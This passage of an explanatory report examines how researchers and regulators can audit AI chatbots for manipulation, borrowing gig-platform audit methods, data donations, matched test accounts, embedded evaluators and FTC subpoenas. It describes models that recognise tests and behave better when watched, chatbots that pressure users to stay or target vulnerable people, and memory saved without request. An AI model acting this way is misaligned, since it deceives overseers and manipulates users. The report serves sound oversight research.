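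Giving success more weight than attempts was reasonable, because the threshold concerns what happens to people. But the study had only 610 participants. If 200 people talk to each of two models and about half change their minds, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the models only if their success rates differ by about 14 percentage points. A smaller improvement could easily go unnoticed. The definition also puts no number on "substantially", which makes the company's conclusion hard for an outsider to check.

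xAI worries about a similar danger, that a model with superhuman powers of manipulation could spread disinformation on a large scale. Its evidence on that point is the codeword game. Two developers can therefore both report that they tested for harmful manipulation when one ran an experiment on hundreds of people and the other had two models play a game.

Either kind of test may also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual, which is known as evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Opus 4.6 uses to recognise a test. This made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and had limited effects on other evaluations. In xAI's automated safety audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested in 9% of cases, and the company acknowledges that the model may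 have recognised other tests without mentioning it.

#### The European rules

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most powerful models should assess. The concern is that models could use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers who sign have to test for this and justify their conclusion that the risk is acceptable, but the code does not prescribe a particular experiment or a pass mark.

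Article 5 of the AI Act is binding and applies to products in use as well as to models. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies whether a system is meant to distort behaviour or does so unintentionally, but in both cases the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Kran and colleagues leave out that condition when they describe the ban, which makes it sound much broader than it is.

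Akbulut and colleagues use a wider definition of manipulation in their tests. They argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, even when it fails or does them no further damage, so attempts matter in themselves. They also point out that an ethical experiment cannot inflict serious harm on its participants. An experiment can show that a technique changes small decisions, but a regulator applying Article 5 has to infer significant harm from that result or find the harm among real users.

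The companion apps show how wide that gap can be. The audit found that the apps pressure users to stay, and the experiment found that such pressure works, at least for a minute or so. But a 40-second delay is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger if the same tactic kept a lonely teenager online past midnight for months. To prove that, a regulator would need the app's records of who tried to leave, what the chatbot replied and how long they stayed.

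## Applying the gig methods to more capable AI systems

Users can already get some of those records. OpenAI lets people download their past ChatGPT conversations, and researchers have begun pooling these downloads much as Worker Info Exchange pooled drivers' trip files. The other gig methods can be adapted to AI assistants, which answer questions, and to agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. But conversations are harder to compare than fares, and a language model may detect that it is being tested.

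### What a chat export contains

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Dash and colleagues recruited 300 regular users who requested their ChatGPT data under Article 15 of the GDPR and donated it for a few dollars. The files held 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply. The donors had written their messages before they knew that researchers would read them. In WildChat, an earlier public collection, users knew from the start that their chats would be shared, and even the heaviest users had shorter conversations than the donors did.

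The study used a language model to check each exchange for suggestions by ChatGPT about where the conversation should go next, which are close to nudges. It found them in 43% of exchanges, and users followed fewer than half of these suggestions. The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period.

That rise could have happened without ChatGPT becoming more persuasive. ChatGPT may have made more suggestions, and longer conversations have room for more of them. If users follow a suggestion in 5% of exchanges, about 10% of two-exchange conversations and about half of 13-exchange conversations will include at least one followed suggestion. Also, a user who accepts an offer to put the answer in a table may simply want a table.

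The files that Karnam and colleagues list leave out the hidden instructions that a company gives its model along with the user's message, as well as other replies that ChatGPT might have given. If OpenAI was testing two ways of ending a conversation and gave one user the pushier version, her export would contain that reply but no sign of the test. American drivers' pay records have a similar gap because they list only the trips that drivers accepted.

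Exports do reveal some of what ChatGPT has recorded about a person. Its memory feature saves facts for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined the files of 80 of the donors and found 2,050 saved memories. ChatGPT had created 96% of these without a recognisable request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were phrased in other ways. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a note that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. About a third of the donors had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

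A driver can only guess whether Uber has noted that she accepts low fares, whereas a ChatGPT user can look up what the memory feature has saved about her. But the user cannot tell from a saved memory how ChatGPT used it, just as Perrig could not tell what delivery platforms did with a courier's language. A model can also respond to signs of loneliness in a message without saving anything.

A chatbot's own account of what it has inferred about a user is not reliable. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a person, had them write something personalised, and then asked each model to sort its own claims about the person into those the facts supported, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions. The paper warns that this kind of self-monitoring is misleading. A company that owes a user an explanation therefore can't simply pass on the model's account.

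Researchers can also collect these files outside Europe. Half of Karnam and colleagues' donors lived in the United States, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria had downloaded with ChatGPT's ordinary export button. The button makes the research easier, but researchers who rely on it depend on a feature that OpenAI could change. Europeans would still have a legal right to their data.

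Conversations are also more private than pay records. People with painful or embarrassing conversations are probably less willing to donate them, and they may be the people a manipulative model would affect most. Even if everyone were equally willing, a group making up 2% of users would supply about six of 300 donors.

Protecting donors' privacy can also deprive researchers of evidence. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of ChatGPT histories, kept no link between a history and its donor. If its researchers had found a disturbing conversation, they could not have asked the donor what happened next. Worker Info Exchange could still ask drivers about their trips because it held the codes that connected the two.

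### Comparing accounts with different histories

Because a chatbot's memory differs from user to user, one user's conversations are poor evidence of how it treats anyone else. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites a study in which the same prompt got different replies in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than from the underlying models. Researchers usually test a model through its API, a direct connection meant for programmers, which bypasses what the chatbot has stored about the user and much of what the company adds in its product. Chen and colleagues' fake Uber passengers had a similar limitation, because they had never taken a ride.

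*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes two ways researchers can give an artificial account a past. They can supply the model with a real WildChat conversation history on a related subject, or with a short invented profile, such as that of a mayor who wants better public health services in the village. Real users were harder to work with because some did not want to log into a chatbot account for the study.

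To find out which part of a person's history affects how a system treats them, researchers have to change one thing at a time. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does this for recommendation systems, using AI agents to operate fake accounts. The researchers define each persona from survey data beforehand and keep its traits separate from its behaviour. Two accounts can then behave the same way but differ in one trait, and any quirk of the agent should affect both equally. To test a chatbot this way, an agent could mention in passing on one account that the user lives alone, and on the other that the user lives with a large family. A month later, it would send the same messages about a bad day at work from both accounts.

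Two chatbot replies to the same question will differ even if the chatbot treats both users alike, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. When seven drivers put their phones on a table, a 12-cent gap between two offers was a real difference between those offers, but a difference in wording between two chatbot replies is very little evidence of different treatment. Suppose a chatbot appeals to guilt in 30% of its replies, whoever the user is. If two people each ask it the same question once, there is a 42% chance that exactly one of them will get a guilt appeal.

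The solution is to collect many replies for each account and compare the rates. With 100 replies per account, a gap of about 13 percentage points or more would be hard to attribute to chance. But each reply has to start from the same history. If the tester asks the same question 100 times from one account, the chatbot may retain the earlier questions, so the tester has to reset the account each time or use 100 identical accounts.

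### Finding a small group of targets

Suppose a chatbot manipulates most users in 1% of their sessions, but a vulnerable 2% of users in 10% of theirs. An auditor could read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, or she could compare 200 sessions with vulnerable users to 200 with otherwise similar users who ask about the same things. The table shows how many cases of manipulation she should expect to find with each method.

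| Sessions examined | Cases if everyone's rate is 1% | Cases if vulnerable users' rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 10 | about 12 |
| 200 with vulnerable users | 2 | 20 |
| 200 with matched other users | 2 | 2 |

The random sample contains only about 20 sessions with vulnerable users, and two of those would be manipulative. The other 980 sessions would add about ten manipulative cases. An auditor would find 12 or more cases about 30% of the time even if there were no targeting, so this total would not alarm her. She would need roughly 25,000 sessions to have a good chance of noticing that the overall rate was 1.18% instead of 1%. Even then, she could not tell whether a few users were being singled out or everyone faced a slightly higher risk.

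Matching the groups produces much clearer evidence with fewer than half the sessions. If the chatbot treated both groups alike, a split of 20 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests.

But the auditor has to know whom to put in the vulnerable group. If only half of the people she picks are targets, she should expect 11 cases against 2, which is still convincing. If only a tenth are, she should expect about 4 against 2 and will probably conclude that nothing is wrong. This could happen if a model targets recently bereaved people while she is testing for age. She can look for likely traits in donated conversations or complaints, then test them on new accounts. The sessions should also come from many people, since 200 sessions with the same ten users would mostly show how the chatbot treats those ten.

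The random sample is used to estimate how common manipulation is across the whole service. The matched groups can't be used for this because they heavily overrepresent vulnerable people.

### When the model recognises the tester

These figures assume that the chatbot treats artificial users as it would treat real ones. However, developers report in recent system cards, the safety reports published with their major models, that models sometimes recognise a test. Some new models show more signs of this than their predecessors. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists this evaluation awareness among the main limits of testing finished models from outside.

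If Uber had fed false data to Chen and colleagues' accounts, somebody there would have had to decide to do it. But a language model can behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company that developed it planned this.

If the chatbot in the example recognises 70% of artificial users and behaves perfectly with them, the tester should expect about 6 cases in the vulnerable group instead of 20, and at most one in the other group. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 about one time in eight.

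The result would be worse still if the model recognised one group as fake more easily than the other. A fake user who is lonely, in debt and unusually trusting may look more like a safety test than one asking for a recipe. If the model recognised 90% of the vulnerable accounts and none of the others, the tester would expect 2 cases in each group, and the results would not show the targeting that real users would still experience.

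Donated conversations avoid this problem because they come from ordinary use. People can also run matched tests on their own accounts, as drivers did with their phones, but a strange question halfway through a long chat might still look like a test.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike outsiders, a company can take a stored conversation, keep the model and the hidden instructions the same, remove the note about the user's fear of failure, and generate the next reply a few hundred times. If the chatbot pressures the user much less often without the note, the note contributed to the pressure. The model would also be less likely to detect that this is a test, because the user's messages are real. An expert could run much the same test on Uber's pricing software.

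In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began giving the kind of access this would need to outside evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets the evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

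Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

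METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can remove, although it is about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research rather than about manipulation. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check its analysis as they can check the Oxford study of Uber, by rerunning the code.

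*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the announcement, argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. The Italian inspectors could query Foodinho's databases without the company's consent. METR's access is still useful, and ending it after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic.

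OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Only Transluce's work is described as covering manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of OpenAI's unpublished tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will see the reasoning that models write before answering, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.

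These transcripts do not come from OpenAI's customers, so the pilot may show whether OpenAI's tests are good but not whether ChatGPT has manipulated anybody. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It is taking no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

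OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

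*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that it also cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The evidence of intent in the Amazon Flex case came from employees' emails, which Amazon would have been unlikely to confirm voluntarily. An evaluator working under these terms might learn that a team chose one version of a chatbot because it kept people talking, but be unable to publish that.

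### The FTC's subpoenas

A regulator can demand information without the company's agreement. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

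The investigation followed a series of safety incidents and is separate from the FTC's inquiry into personalised prices and pay, which began two days later. Nothing reported so far shows that the FTC is asking about manipulation, but it could do so under its powers over unfair and deceptive practices. The most useful documents would be the results of a company's experiments comparing versions of its chatbot, and employees' messages about which one to release. A company that had measured how long each version kept people talking would have better evidence of the effect than any outsider could collect.

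Subpoenas are slow, however. The Amazon Flex case took about two years from the FTC's first demand to its final order. AI companies now release new models every few months, so a similar investigation would probably end long after the model it examined had been replaced. The company would need to preserve the old model, its instructions and its test results for anyone to repeat the experiments.

### How well the comparison with gig apps holds

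The case for using the gig methods on AI systems is that the two situations are similar. Drivers can't see the pay formula, just as chatbot users can't see the instructions behind a reply. Gig platforms and chatbots can both adapt to information about a person, and the companies that own them may choose between versions using a metric users never see, such as hours online or length of conversation. Language models may be more worrying than gig platforms because a chatbot can write a new plea for each person who says goodbye, whereas Uber had to write its log-off message in advance.

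The most important difference is that pay has a common unit and manipulation does not. Calacci and Pentland could tell Shipt workers to the cent how a new formula had changed their pay. Somebody has to judge how manipulative a reply is, and Google DeepMind's automated judge was unreliable on difficult cases. Investigators can measure consequences instead, such as minutes spent or money paid, but a long conversation isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation, because it may have been good for the user.

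When agents spend money, investigators can again compare outcomes in money. Suppose two people ask the same agent for a hotel near the same station on the same night, and it books one a room for £90 and the other a similar room for £120. An investigator can repeat that request with many matched accounts and compare the prices. She should also record which hotels the agent found but did not mention. An agent could quote everyone the same price for each hotel and still show the more expensive ones to people who had paid more in the past, much as Uber could send lower-paying trips to drivers who had accepted them before.

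A model's replies vary more than a fixed pay rule does. Shipt's old formula always gave the same pay for the same order, so a single order could show that the company had changed it. A chatbot may pressure a user to keep chatting one day and let her leave the next, with no change in the software. Repeated sampling can give a fairly stable estimate of how often it applies pressure, but only for the version tested. The contrast is also smaller for Uber, whose dynamic pay is much harder to work out than Shipt's old formula was.

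Finally, a model may manipulate people without anyone having designed it to, as the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. If that happened in a real product, a search of the company's emails for a plan would find nothing, and the behavior might not count as manipulation under definitions that require intent. Gig platforms' pricing software could also learn from drivers' choices to make low offers to particular people without anyone planning it. In either case, investigators would need to look at what the company rewarded the system for and at any test results that showed the company the problem before release.
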